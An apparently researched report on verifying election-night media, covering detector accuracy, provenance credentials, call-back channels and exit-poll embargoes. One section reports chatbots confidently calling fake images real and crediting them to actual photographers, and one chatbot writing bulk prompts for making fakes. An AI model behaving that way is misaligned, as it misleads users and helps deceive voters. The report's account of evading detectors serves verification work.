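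Careless mistakes are also getting rarer. When Brennan Center researchers asked AI tools for fake election documents and scenes, the tools often added government seals and real officials that nobody had requested, according to Lawrence Norden, a co-author of the study, in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. The older advice to look for mangled hands and strange eyes is out of date because such signs have largely disappeared, an expert told CBS News for *Can you spot an AI image?* *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, by Das for the research group Epoch AI, reports that American adults recognised images from early versions of the generator Midjourney about 71% of the time. For models released since 2025 the figure was 54%, and guessing would give about 50%.

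Sound recordings are harder to check because they show no room or ballots to compare. With the Slovak recording of 2023, a checker could do little more than ask the two people whose voices it imitated, look for signs of editing and try to find out where those people had been.

### Asking, and writing down the answer

When a post attributes words to someone, AFP's fact-checkers look for a recording or official transcript, read the person's own accounts and contact the person. A recording or transcript was enough to check the false Ken Paxton statement, because Paxton had just given a concession speech.

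For the shredder video, the checker calls the county clerk, using a number from the newsroom's own files, not one that came with the video. The checker asks questions whose answers someone else could check, such as whether there is a shredder in the room, who was working there at 9:30, and whether the number of ballots that arrived matches the number staff have scanned. A bare denial is weaker evidence, because a clerk whose staff had destroyed ballots might deny it too.

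Asking the clerk can take the longest, and adding newsroom staff won't speed it up. The clerk may be running the count, and ten newsrooms may be calling at once.

The last step is to write down what the check established. Tow Center's *Amateur Footage* describes how Storyful, a company that verifies online video for newsrooms, labelled a video's source, date and location separately. A single "verified" label doesn't show which of these the checker never confirmed. At the AP, the staff member closest to the story by location or expertise checked the content, then a wider group screened it, and the social media team had to approve it before distribution. The AP did not run a video that failed any of these steps, however gripping it was.

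The AP has since put its tools on one dashboard, AP Verify, and sells access to other newsrooms. Brooker's *AP launches verification dashboard for publishers to meet ‘demand for authenticity’* lists geolocation, landmark recognition, transcription and an alert that a colleague is already checking the same item. On election night, the alert may save more time than any of the other tools.

By 10:15 p.m., the newsroom might have recorded that the first copy of the hypothetical video appeared at 9:38, the account was created in October, the uploader hasn't replied, the room matches a press photograph, the ballots match the sample, and the clerk hasn't been reached. After 35 minutes of competent work, the newsroom still doesn't know whether the video is real, so it marks the video "do not use." No single match can show that a clip is genuine, although one mismatch would have exposed a fake in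 five minutes.

### What a detector's score means

Detection software uses a statistical model trained on many genuine and synthetic files until it can mostly tell them apart. It gives each new file a score, usually a percentage, that generally measures how closely the file resembles the synthetic examples in the training data. The 88.4% that one tool gave the voice in the Cleveland clip is therefore not necessarily the chance that the voice was synthetic. To estimate that chance, a checker would also have to know how often the tool gives that score to genuine files of the same kind, and how common fakes are among the files it examines.

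Detectors do best on files like those they were trained on. An election-night clip may have been sent through WhatsApp, cropped and captioned, and it may come from a generator that the detector wasn't trained on. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested leading open-source detectors on genuine and fake material that had circulated online in 2024, including 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, and compared the results with those on older test sets.

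The performance measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine file. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. AUC fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, enough to bring a nearly perfect detector close to random guessing. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts.

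Re-recording also makes audio deepfake detectors less reliable. In *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025), Müller and colleagues played synthetic speech through loudspeakers and recorded it again, using 109 combinations of speaker and microphone. For the best of six open-source detectors, the equal error rate rose from 4.7% to 18.2%. This is the error rate when a detector is set to miss the same percentage of fakes as it wrongly flags of genuine files. Retraining the detector on simulated room echoes only brought the rate down to 11.0%. A forger can re-record a clip deliberately in a minute, but people also do it innocently when they film a television or play a voice message for a friend to record.

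Both studies date from 2025. Generators have improved since then, and companies have presumably retrained their detectors, so the figures may not apply to the tools of November 2026. But some of the files a newsroom tests will always come from generators newer than its detector.

The BBC's *Deepfake detection for journalism* (2025) describes prototype detectors that the corporation builds itself, partly to control the data and show journalists the reasons for a result. Knowing the training data helps staff tell when a clip falls outside it. Aimee Rinehart, who manages AI products at the AP, told Brooker that the tools in AP Verify sometimes raise false flags and that the agency would never recommend publishing on a tool's result alone.

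### How often a flag is right

Even a fairly good detector can be wrong most of the times it flags an item. Suppose, for illustration, that a newsroom runs 1,000 items through a detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine items.

If 20% of 1,000 items are fake, the detector flags 180 of the 200 fakes and 80 of the 800 genuine items. Of those 260 flags, 180 are correct, or about 69%.

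A detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine items can still be wrong about most of the items it flags. If 50 of 1,000 items are fake, it flags 45 of them, along with 95 of the 950 genuine items. Only 32% of its 140 flags are correct, because genuine items far outnumber fakes.

In general, if a share p of items are fake and the detector catches a share d of the fakes and wrongly flags a share f of the genuine items, the share of flags that are right is

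dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

The second column of figures below uses an error rate of 18%, close to what Müller and colleagues measured on re-recorded speech.

| Share of items that are fake | Flags that are right, 10% error rate | Flags that are right, 18% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | 19% |
| 20% | 69% | 53% |
| 50% | 90% | 82% |

Fakes are probably a small minority of the items tested if staff run the detector on everything that arrives. If they test only clips that already look suspicious, the share of fakes is higher, so a flag is more likely to be correct. A flag would also be more likely to be correct during a burst of fakes, but staff would have far more items to check.

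A second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes. With 5% fakes and two detectors that err independently, both would flag about 40 fakes and 10 genuine items, so an item flagged by both would be fake 81% of the time. If the detectors learned from similar data and misjudge the same compressed clips, that figure could stay near 32%. Calls from five decision desks have the same weakness when they all rely on one vote count.

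The lack of a flag is more informative than a flag. In the 5% case, only 5 of the 860 unflagged items are fakes. A newsroom could reasonably use a detector to decide which clips to examine first, but a forger with the same detector can keep revising a fake until it passes.

### The Brennan Center's chatbot tests

Many people now ask chatbots about suspicious pictures. The Brennan Center tests described earlier, published as *Does AI Fight or Fuel Election Disinformation?* (2026), also measured how well that works.

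The six chatbots that refused to endorse false claims did so even though the researchers posed as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories, drew on the profiles and posts of real election deniers, and kept questioning the answers. The chatbots were less reliable on details. Half of all responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation. One in three had a factual error and one in three had broken links or misleading citations, so about one in six must have had both. In an example from Ahmed, Claude correctly rejected the idea that one bribed worker could rig an election, then added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires.

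The researchers also asked the chatbots for a hundred ready-made prompts, to see whether one person could produce fakes in bulk. Most refused, but xAI's Grok wrote them.

Finally, the researchers gave the chatbots the fake images, audio and video that the tools had made and asked whether each item was authentic. Most chatbots got it wrong, sometimes about images they had made themselves. Norden told Hendrix that the chatbots often described AI images as real, attached them to events and credited them to actual photographers. Those details make a wrong answer look researched, which is worse than an answer of "I don't know".

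California's AI Transparency Act, in force since the start of August 2026, requires companies to embed a label in the images their tools generate. Norden said that Google's Gemini was the only chatbot in the study to read such data afterwards, and that its answers improved and became more cautious. But one company's tool may not recognise another's label. In October, *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) found that most chatbots still weren't looking for the labels.

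The chatbots did well on claims that people had debunked for years and badly on files, which had no such record. Their accuracy on new claims should fall somewhere in between, and other tests had mixed results. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026), published by NPR, reported that popular chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia and did better than search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, got false answers from several models about fakes then circulating, both before and after it published articles on them. *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reported that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated accusations from the fake video about James Talarico.

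Norden argues that election conspiracy theories are rarely new, so a chatbot with information about the old ballot-dump story can deal with this year's version. That is fair for general themes, but it doesn't help a newsroom establish at 9:40 p.m. whether something happened in a particular room that evening.

### The liar's dividend

The liar's dividend is the benefit a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term and argued that such denials become more believable as people learn how good deepfakes are. In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of the crowd meeting Kamala Harris at Detroit's airport was AI-generated. Other people had filmed and photographed the same crowd from other positions, and their footage was much stronger evidence than any analysis of the one picture could have been.

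Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested the effect in *The Liar's Dividend* (American Political Science Review, 2025). In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults learned of real scandals involving politicians and then read a hypothetical response from the politician. Falsely calling the story misinformation raised support for the politician and worked better than apologising or staying silent. It worked when participants had read about the scandal, but was largely ineffective when they had watched a video of it.

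That exception may not last, because the experiments took place before convincing AI video was widely available, when participants had good reason to trust what they saw. Eliot Higgins, the founder of Bellingcat, told The Verge that the flood of fakes has given bad actors "a handy 'it could be AI' excuse" for dismissing real footage. Warnings about deepfakes might add to the problem. *Don't Panic Yet*, a review of the evidence published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that alarm about AI and elections could itself reduce trust in democracy. Researchers would need to repeat the experiments with current video to find out whether the dividend has grown.

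For a newsroom, proving that a genuine clip is genuine may be harder than exposing a fake. Anyone who wants to discredit the clip can try several detectors until one flags it. For example, if five detectors each wrongly flagged 10% of genuine files, and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one would flag a particular genuine clip would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. A candidate caught on tape needs only one such result to dispute the clip. The newsroom then has to produce the original file, the person who recorded it and preferably a second recording, and that person may have good reasons to stay anonymous. Signed provenance, a tamper-evident record of where a file came from, would help if the recording device had created one.

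### Checking the claim instead

Checking a file's authenticity doesn't settle whether the event happened, which is what the public mostly needs to know. Genuine photographs could have illustrated the false story about Westchester. Fake videos can also depict a real conflict, as in November 2025, when TikTok accounts shared dozens of AI-generated videos of supposed victims of Sudan's civil war. BBC Verify debunked one of the videos on its live page, and separately used satellite pictures and NASA's heat-detection data to confirm that fires were burning around the Sudanese city of Babanusa.

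The shredder video could also be genuine and harmless, if the worker was shredding blank test ballots. A perfect detector would correctly label it authentic, but the caption would still be false. It is more useful to ask the clerk whether the county can account for every ballot. The answer doesn't depend on the video, so it would also cover any other video of ballot shredding in that county that night, whereas each new file would need its own checks. A newsroom with only a few minutes should therefore usually check the claim first.

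This works when someone keeps independent records of the thing claimed, as election offices do for ballots and campaigns do for their candidates' public statements. It fails for private conversations, such as a party leader's phone call with a journalist, because nobody keeps a register of them. With a recording like the Slovak one, the newsroom has to rely on the file, the denials of the people involved and a detector that may be little better than guessing.

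## Authentication channels agreed in advance

A newsroom that can't tell from a recording whether a county clerk said something can ask the clerk, as long as it already knows how to reach the right person. Suppose a county election office and the local newsrooms agree before election night that the office will announce any delay on its own website and confirm it from one phone number. A video, email or call that arrives some other way then isn't confirmation, however convincing it is, so nobody has to judge how good a forgery is. The message may still be true, because a clerk can lose a phone or find the website down, but the newsroom treats it as unconfirmed until someone has checked through the agreed channels.

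Second-channel confirmation means checking a claim through a separate route agreed beforehand. To get past it, a forger has to take over the agreed phone line, website or account on election night. AI video generators don't help with that, but chatbots can write phishing emails that might.

### Call-backs, pass-phrases and named people

The simplest channel is a list of phone numbers. If someone rings a newsroom claiming to be a deputy clerk with a new total, the journalist hangs up and dials the number on the list. This works because the journalist chooses the number, so the list doesn't have to be secret. The non-profit Center for Tech and Civic Life already maintains a dataset of websites and contact details for all of the 7,000-odd local election offices in the country, according to StateScoop's *Election offices are slowly adopting .gov domains, report finds*.

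A follow-up conversation doesn't independently verify a message if the forger arranged it. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction that claimed to be from the chief financial officer. The employee suspected phishing, but then joined a video call with deepfakes of the officer and several colleagues, and afterwards transferred about $25 million. A phone call to head office would probably have prevented the transfer.

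Calling back doesn't always work, because a clerk evacuated from the office may be phoning on a borrowed mobile. In that case, the clerk can use a pass-phrase that the two sides agreed in person or on an earlier call. Unlike a phone number, a pass-phrase has to stay secret, so each office needs its own and should change it for every election. A question that only the real person could answer serves the same purpose without preparation. In 2024 a Ferrari executive doubted a caller who sounded like the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, and asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

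It isn't publicly known whether newsrooms and election offices use pass-phrases on election night, and any that do would have good reason to keep it quiet. Setting up phrases with the 20 or 30 counties likely to decide a close race is easy, but with 7,000 offices the phrases would leak or people would forget them.

Campaigns and election offices can also tell newsrooms in advance who will speak for them that night, and name a deputy in case that person is unavailable. Journalists then know not to treat a volunteer's rumour or a claim from an anonymous "senior adviser" as official. Naming a spokesperson does little against a cloned voice, because people who are often on television are among the easiest to imitate, as the Biden robocall of 2024 showed. The name is therefore only useful with a phone number, and journalists should give no weight to recognising the voice.

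### Confirming a concession

The AP doesn't call races based on concessions, but newsrooms report concessions and need a way to confirm them.

A losing candidate usually concedes in a private phone call to the winner and then in a public speech. If the losing campaign's spokesperson confirms the call and the winning campaign separately confirms receiving it, a forger would have had to fool or imitate both. Reporters from several organisations normally attend the speech, and their recordings can be compared.

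A newsroom could make these habits a rule and report a concession only if its own or a pooled camera recorded the candidate, or if both campaigns confirmed the concession call when the newsroom phoned them. This proposal is more detailed than the AP's published policy. The rule should also cover refusals to concede, such as the forged Ken Paxton statement, which would have failed at once because no camera had recorded it.

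The rule can't guarantee that a concession will last. Al Gore's concession call to George W. Bush in 2000 was genuine, but Gore later took it back. The rule would also be slow for a House candidate in a safe seat who has no press officer and isn't holding an election-night party, but few people would be waiting for that concession.

### Official websites and results pages

Voters can't ring a private number, and most rely on a web address. *Gov for election offices*, a page on the domain's registration site, explains that the .gov domain is free and open only to verified US government organisations, while anyone in the world can buy a .com, .org or .us address. When misleading texts reached Georgia voters on Election Day 2026, the secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, told people to check their polling place on the state's My Voter page, according to 95.5 WSB's *Brad Raffensperger warns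 about misleading text messages targeting voters* (2026). That advice works whatever the text looks like, and nobody has to find out who sent it.

Most election offices still don't use the .gov domain. A 2022 study by the Center for Democracy and Technology, excerpted in Democracy Chronicles, found that 1,747 of 7,010 election websites (25%) used it. Two years later the Bipartisan Policy Center found 31%, according to Route Fifty's *Elections offices slowly turn to .gov domain in the fight against misinformation* (2024). At that rate, about three points a year, the last office would switch in the late 2040s. Comparitech, a technology research site, counted only county websites and found that 57% did not use .gov. The remaining 43% is a higher share than in the other two counts, which suggests that the towns and cities that run elections in some states lag furthest behind.

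Harris County, Texas, which has nearly five million residents, used harrisvotes.com as its official election site when the 2022 study came out. The researchers pointed out that someone could register harriselections.com and publish false results there. A reader couldn't tell from the addresses alone which site belonged to the county.

People register many such names. In January 2026 the security company Check Point found about 1,300 new domains containing "election" and 2,957 containing "vote", according to PBS News' *Why a surge of election-related websites could spell rising cyber threats* (2026). Route Fifty's *Hackers are already laying groundwork to disrupt the 2026 midterms, research says* (2026) reported that Check Point found about 1,140 and 4,000 respectively in the month to 14 May. Check Point cautioned that a registration alone doesn't show bad intent, and many of these domains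 must belong to candidates, campaigns and civic groups. These counts don't show how many impostor sites were running on 3 November.

A standard called DMARC lets the owner of an email domain tell other mail systems to reject messages that falsely carry its address. Without it, a forger may be able to send a newsroom an email that appears to come from a county's real address. Enterprise Security Tech reported that 94% of counties in Oklahoma, 72% in Mississippi and 71% in Texas lacked DMARC. DMARC doesn't stop someone who uses a lookalike domain, which is one reason a newsroom should phone the county back even after a plausible email.

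Enterprise Security Tech listed Arizona, Delaware and Hawaii as having every official election website on .gov, and put Ohio at 99% and Nebraska at 97%. A Washington State law reproduced by CounselStack requires county auditors to adopt .gov for their election systems and websites by 1 July 2027.

An official web address shows who owns a site, but not whether its content is accurate. *Midterm elections will likely see increased effects of misinformation* (Gross, 2025) reports that in June 2025 Iranian hackers got into the Arizona secretary of state's site and replaced candidates' photographs with a picture of Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini. That change was obvious, but a small change to a vote total would have been much harder to notice, so a newsroom that doubts a county's page should compare it with the state's page and then phone.

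News organisations get their totals through an authenticated feed, in which the supplier's computers prove their identity to the customer's and encrypt the connection. This stops an outsider from altering the numbers on the way, but it doesn't prevent errors at the source. The AP's Nevada error of 4 November 2026, for example, reached customers through an authenticated feed.

### What Content Credentials record

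Content Credentials extend the idea from people and websites to individual files. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a non-profit body hosted by the Linux Foundation. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) compares a credential to a tamper-evident packet that travels with the file. It works like this:

1. A camera or program creates a picture, video, recording or document and calculates a hash from it, a short code that changes if anybody alters the file.
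2. It writes a record containing the hash and some facts about the file, such as the time, the tool used and whether AI generated it.
3. It signs the record with a private key. A certificate from an approved authority links that key to the product or organisation that signed.
4. If someone edits the file in a program that supports the standard, the program adds its own signed entry, so that the history grows with each step.
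5. A reader uploads the file to a checking site, which recalculates the hash, tests the signature and looks for the signer on C2PA's trust list.

The site gives three main results. "Valid" means that nobody has changed the file or the record since signing, but the signer may not be on the trust list. "Trusted" means the record is intact and the signer is on the list. The third is that the site finds no credentials.

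The signer behind a trusted result is often a device or a piece of software, and the standard itself no longer records anyone's identity. Publishers that want their name on a file need an additional identity statement, according to IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body. A picture can therefore carry a trusted signature from a camera without any indication of who took it.

The signature also can't show that the scene was real. Whoever filmed the staged video of Bucks County ballots in 2024 could have used a camera that signs its files, and the video would have passed every check. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* notes that C2PA doesn't intend the system to judge directly whether content is trustworthy. The Forum is also concerned about privacy. A poll worker who films wrongdoing may not want the file to record which device took it and when, and C2PA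 acknowledges in its own documents that the system could cause people to lose control over their personal information.

For most of the C2PA standard's life, the "trusted" label meant little, because getting onto an interim list took hardly more than emailing in a certificate, according to Kaptur's *Content provenance grows up*. C2PA opened a formal conformance programme in June 2025, and only products that pass it can now produce signatures that validate as trusted. Quinn (2025), who works on the standard for IPTC, set out the timetable for the old list, which C2PA froze on 1 January 2026. Its certificates remain usable until they expire, so two generations of signatures were in circulation on election night.

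### Why a missing signature proves little

A screenshot of a picture doesn't carry the picture's credential, and neither does a copy exported through software that discards metadata. Social networks also commonly strip metadata from uploads. In October 2025 the Washington Post posted a video from OpenAI's Sora generator, with its credential attached, to eight platforms. Only YouTube gave viewers any sign that the video was artificial, and it put the notice in the description, where few people look.

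C2PA has two ways to recover a lost credential. A watermark is data hidden in the picture or sound, which should survive a screenshot or re-recording and point back to the original credential. A fingerprint is a number computed from the pixels or sound waves, which a service can match against a database, as a phone does to recognise a song. C2PA acknowledges that people can remove or fake watermarks and that fingerprint matches are only probable, and recommends using both together with the credential.

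C2PA also advises people to treat content with missing credentials "cautiously". That is reasonable for any unfamiliar file, but on election night a missing credential gives almost no extra reason for caution. Suppose, for illustration, that a newsroom receives 1,000 clips, of which 200 are fake, and that no fake carries a trusted camera signature. If 2% of the 800 genuine clips arrive with their signatures intact, 984 clips have none, and 20.3% of those are fake, compared with 20% of all the clips.

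If 90% of genuine clips arrived signed, only 280 clips would be unsigned, and 71% of those would be fake. A missing signature would then be a strong warning. This could happen for clips from a closed group, such as a newsroom's own photographers, long before it happens for clips from the public's phones.

### Who had adopted them by 2026

By 14 May 2026, C2PA had approved 54 products from 31 companies, and more than 120 other companies had expressed interest. C2PA also warned buyers about a queue. Other products use the standard without C2PA approval, and their signatures may not work everywhere.

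| Group | In use | Main limit on election night |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras and phones | Sony's PXW-Z300 video camera and some Sony stills cameras; Google's Pixel 10 | Most eyewitnesses have something else |
| Newsrooms | The BBC and CBC/Radio-Canada attach credentials to some of what they make or verify | Copies on social media may lose them |
| AI companies | OpenAI marks the images and videos it generates | People can strip the mark or use another tool |
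| Platforms | LinkedIn and YouTube display credentials; TikTok signs content | Viewers have to notice them |

The camera entry for video comes from the Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*, and most of the others come from Wikipedia's article *Content Credentials*. *The C2PA Trust Layer in 2026* (Wondrasek, 2026) added the Pixel 10 and TikTok, though it is a post on a software company's blog. Sony's system for press photographers began with still pictures and selected news agencies, so the cameras most likely to sign a file mostly belong to people editors already know how to reach.

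C2PA tells publishers to put an explanation next to its "Cr" icon because most of the public won't recognise it yet. The best test so far is by Kevin Feng and colleagues, who in 2023 showed 595 people in the United States and Britain social media pictures with and without provenance information. The information made participants more doubtful of deceptive pictures, especially composites. But when it was incomplete or invalid, some participants also disbelieved honest pictures. An honest photograph whose provenance record breaks on the way to the viewer could therefore be believed less than one that never had a record. The experiment is three years old and measured belief in a calm online survey, so nobody knows how people would react to a broken credential during a close count on election night.

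### Genuine accounts in the wrong hands

At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, the AP's main Twitter account falsely reported two explosions at the White House and said Barack Obama was hurt. Hackers had taken over the account shortly after phishing emails reached AP staff, and a group called the Syrian Electronic Army claimed responsibility. The Dow Jones index fell by about 140 points, or 1%, in roughly two minutes, and S&P 500 shares briefly lost about $136 billion in value. Prices recovered within minutes, after AP staff and the White House denied the report.

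Everyone who believed that post had followed the usual advice to check who sent it. The account was real and belonged to an organisation with a very good record. Readers who checked the AP's news wire would still have had reason to doubt the post, because an attack on the White House would certainly have appeared there and did not. A second channel is most useful when, as in this case, a missing story is evidence against the claim. Race calls meet that condition. The AP sends them to customers through its feed, so a broadcaster could check a surprising post against the feed in seconds, and the public could check the AP's website.

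In January 2024, an attacker used a different method to take over the X account of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. The attacker got a mobile carrier to move the phone number linked to the account to a new SIM card, used the number to reset the password, and announced that the regulator had approved bitcoin funds. The same trick would defeat a call-back to a spokesperson's mobile, so an election office's landline is a safer entry on the list, with the mobile as a reserve.

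Attackers can sometimes take over an account using login details that are already exposed. Check Point found about 9,500 exposed logins connected with ActBlue, the main Democratic fundraising platform, and about 6,500 with WinRed, its Republican counterpart. These would mostly be useful for fraud, but anyone who reuses one of these passwords for a campaign's social media account has exposed that account too.

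Signing keys can fail in the same way. Someone managed to combine other images with authentic photographs in a Nikon camera and still get a valid signature, and Nikon revoked the certificates. No key was stolen, but the effect was similar, because the company's signature no longer distinguished real pictures from altered ones. Revocation is the right remedy, but it also casts doubt on honest photographers who used the same model, possibly on election night, when they most need their pictures to pass verification.

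### What the federal cuts removed

Through 2024, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran the closest thing the country had to a shared channel for all election offices. It also funded the Elections Infrastructure Information Sharing and Analysis Center (EI-ISAC). The non-profit Center for Internet Security operates EI-ISAC, and all 50 states had joined it by late 2018. In 2023 and 2024, CISA carried out more than 700 cybersecurity assessments and 1,300 physical security assessments for local election offices, according to a statement the Brennan Center (2026) submitted to a House Democrats' hearing.

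The channel let each office find out what was happening to the others. A few days after the 2024 election, the EI-ISAC emailed members about another round of emailed bomb threats in several states. Route Fifty's *Trump's cuts to federal cybersecurity agency CISA leave election officials worried* (2025) quotes the message, which listed the source of the threats and told offices what to do if they received one. A clerk who received a threat could then quickly see that it was part of a batch.

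Reporters had a similar channel in 2024, when CISA ran a war room and updated them every few hours on problems around the country, according to a New York Times passage quoted in Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026). A newsroom with a video from an unfamiliar county could ask one office whether anyone had reported trouble there.

The Trump administration cut about 1,000 CISA employees and ended about $10 million a year in funding for the EI-ISAC and its sister organisation for state and local governments. Paul Lux, the chair of the EI-ISAC, told Bloomberg Government that CISA didn't open its Election Day situation room in November 2025 (*US Elections Face Security Test as DHS Cuts Local Support*, 2025). Raffensperger, a Republican, counted 30 federal threat briefings in Georgia in 2020 and none in 2026, according to NOTUS's *States Are Struggling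 to Replace the Election Cybersecurity Infrastructure Trump Dismantled*.

Trust in CISA fell along with funding. Arizona didn't report the 2025 hack of its website to the agency, and the state's two senators wrote that officials there no longer trusted it to help. In Votebeat's *Election officials say trust with CISA is broken* (2026), election technology companies said they had begun to withhold sensitive information. Nextgov/FCW's *Federal drawdown of election support ‘destroyed’ ongoing relationships, experts say* (2026) reported that officials from Michigan and Georgia described damaged coordination at the House Democrats' hearing in April 2026. Even if funding returns, a channel will miss information if people are reluctant to use it.

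CISA did try to restart the work. In August, 85 days before the vote, it held one of its first broad calls with state officials, according to Landers and Adams's *State voting officials join CISA security call with election 85 days away*. On 24 September it released a 13-page security plan, in which ABC News' *40 days to midterms* (2026) found no mention of specific threats from Russia, Iran or China that year. Arizona still planned to accept federal help on Election Day, according to DiMolfetta's *Renewed CISA support comes too late for midterm prep* (2026). But CNN reported just before the vote that the channels for warning election officials about foreign threats were at their weakest since 2016, as quoted in Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026).

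Many Republicans regard CISA's earlier work on misinformation as government pressure on lawful speech, and the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees CISA, has described it as "censorship, branding, and electioneering". Kris Warner, West Virginia's Republican secretary of state, said some help had continued, including free security reviews of public websites. The objection to federal officials judging what is true is serious, but it doesn't apply to passing on the source address of a bomb threat.

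States replaced much of the technical service themselves. Minnesota expected to spend about $250,000 on private security testing. Votebeat found that informal phone calls, email lists and association meetings had replaced the national communication system, while the EI-ISAC became a service for paying members. The EI-ISAC planned to reopen the situation room in 2026 with private vendors. Steve Simon, Minnesota's secretary of state, told NOTUS that intelligence briefings were the hardest to replace because a state can't "just go to a store and buy" them.

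Some version of the replacement was apparently working on 3 November. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Election security center reports limited threats as voting glitches fuel fraud claims*, reported from an election security centre, presumably the EI-ISAC's, on a bomb threat that briefly moved voting outdoors at an Ohio polling place. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Election office reports failed attempts to hack its online services*, reported that the centre's analysts had received no reports of a foreign influence operation by 9:30 p.m. Eastern, though one state office had seen failed hacking attempts and five surges of traffic to its page for finding ballot drop boxes. The absence of reports is mildly reassuring, but not every office still belongs to the network that collects them, and the quiet night didn't test how fast a warning would have travelled.

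### What is worth the upkeep

| Channel | Status in November 2026 | Cost | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call-back list | In use | A few minutes per office, repeated each election | Busy lines, stolen mobile numbers |
| Pass-phrases | Not publicly known | Small for 30 offices, too great for 7,000 | Leaks |
| Concession confirmed by both sides | Proposal | Almost nothing | Candidates without staff |
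| .gov website | 31% of offices in 2024 | Free domain, but staff time to move | A hacked page |
| Authenticated feed | In use | Subscription | A wrong entry at the source |
| Content Credentials | Partly in use | New equipment and software, certificates | Stripping, staged scenes |
| National situation room | CISA's closed in 2025, with a private one planned | Formerly part of about $10 million a year | Members who can't pay or don't trust it |

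Call-backs give the most protection for the effort because they work against any kind of fake and need no new technology. If confirming one phone number took ten minutes per office, one person would need about 1,170 hours, or 29 weeks, to cover 7,000 offices. For a newsroom interested in only 300 counties, one person could finish in just over a week. The AP has a head start over most newsrooms because its vote count reporters already deal with county offices. Smaller newsrooms could save most of the effort by sharing one list.

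Content Credentials cost much more and currently help least with anonymous phone clips, the material that worries newsrooms most. They're more promising for files passed between parties that already know each other, such as a photographer and an agency. On election night, a newsroom could use them to confirm that footage labelled as the BBC's came from the BBC, provided it gets the original file.

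All of these channels need someone to respond, and the smallest offices have the fewest staff. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes weakening cooperation before the midterms. The offices that relied most on free federal help are least able to buy a replacement. In a county where one clerk runs the count, answers the phone and updates the website, anyone using a call-back list may get a busy signal for two hours.

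One possible remedy is for the office to agree in advance to post a short notice on its official site every half hour until the count ends, giving the number of ballots counted, the number still to count and any incident. Each notice might take the clerk two minutes and would save answering newsrooms one by one. If a notice didn't appear, reporters would know to start phoning, although the most likely explanation would be that the clerk was busy.

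## Embargoes and rules for holding a story

A holding rule keeps a claim unpublished until it meets stated conditions. It settles in advance what a newsroom does with a suspicious video when, for example, it can't reach the county clerk to check it. Two other election-night delays apply to information that is probably genuine. News organisations embargo exit-poll figures until a set hour, and some countries make it an offence to publish results before voting ends.

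### Exit polls in quarantine

Exit-poll interviewers work all day, so the networks have figures on how people voted long before the polls close. In 1980 NBC reported that Ronald Reagan had beaten Jimmy Carter while people on the West Coast were still voting. Pickert's *A Brief History Of* traces the present restrictions to the argument that followed. Major news organisations have agreed not to release exit-poll data that could characterise a race until all polls in that state have closed, according to *Explaining Exit Polls* (2022), a guide from AAPOR, the American pollsters' professional association.

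Exit-poll figures leaked anyway on 2 November 2004. At 1:45 p.m. Eastern time, Talking Points Memo, a blog that favoured John Kerry, called the first exit polls "close, but encouraging", according to The Irish Times' *False dawn for Kerry as exit polls weaved a tangled web*. Another blog, MyDD, posted results from 12 states at 1:58, with Kerry four points ahead in Ohio and three in Florida, according to a Wall Street Journal chronology quoted in Blogads' *WSJ chronicles exit poll dissemination via blogs*. The Drudge Report followed at 2:20, and share prices began to fall steeply as traders heard the news. The online magazine Slate followed at 3:15. Just before 3:30, less than two hours after the Talking Points Memo post, the Wall Street Journal's own website reported that Kerry led in key states, though it questioned the data.

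The exit polls were also wrong. The Columbia Journalism Review noted that at 7:30 p.m. Slate still had Kerry ahead in Florida by 51% to 49%, but George W. Bush won the state by five points. In their own evaluation, quoted in Mystery Pollster's *Breaking News*, the pollsters mainly blamed higher participation among Kerry voters. A small difference in participation is enough to distort a poll. For illustration, if 55% of one candidate's voters and 50% of the other's agreed to take part, a tied race would look like a lead of nearly five points.

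In an account published by Gallup, CNN's contact at the polling firms recalled that the pollsters warned every network early on that evening that their samples might overstate the Kerry vote. Blog readers got the numbers without that warning, or with a vaguer one from the blogger. MyDD told its readers to doubt the figures, then added "but it looks great!" The site Command Post used the headline "Grain of Salt", according to the Sun Journal.

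Slate defended publishing exit polls in a statement quoted by NYU Journalism's *No Leaks for Slate*. It accused the broadcasters of knowing the result by dinner time and pretending otherwise, partly for the drama and partly from fear of the government. The objection to pretence is reasonable, but the 2004 exit polls had not settled the result by dinner time. The embargo had limited the polls to people who knew how weak the evidence was.

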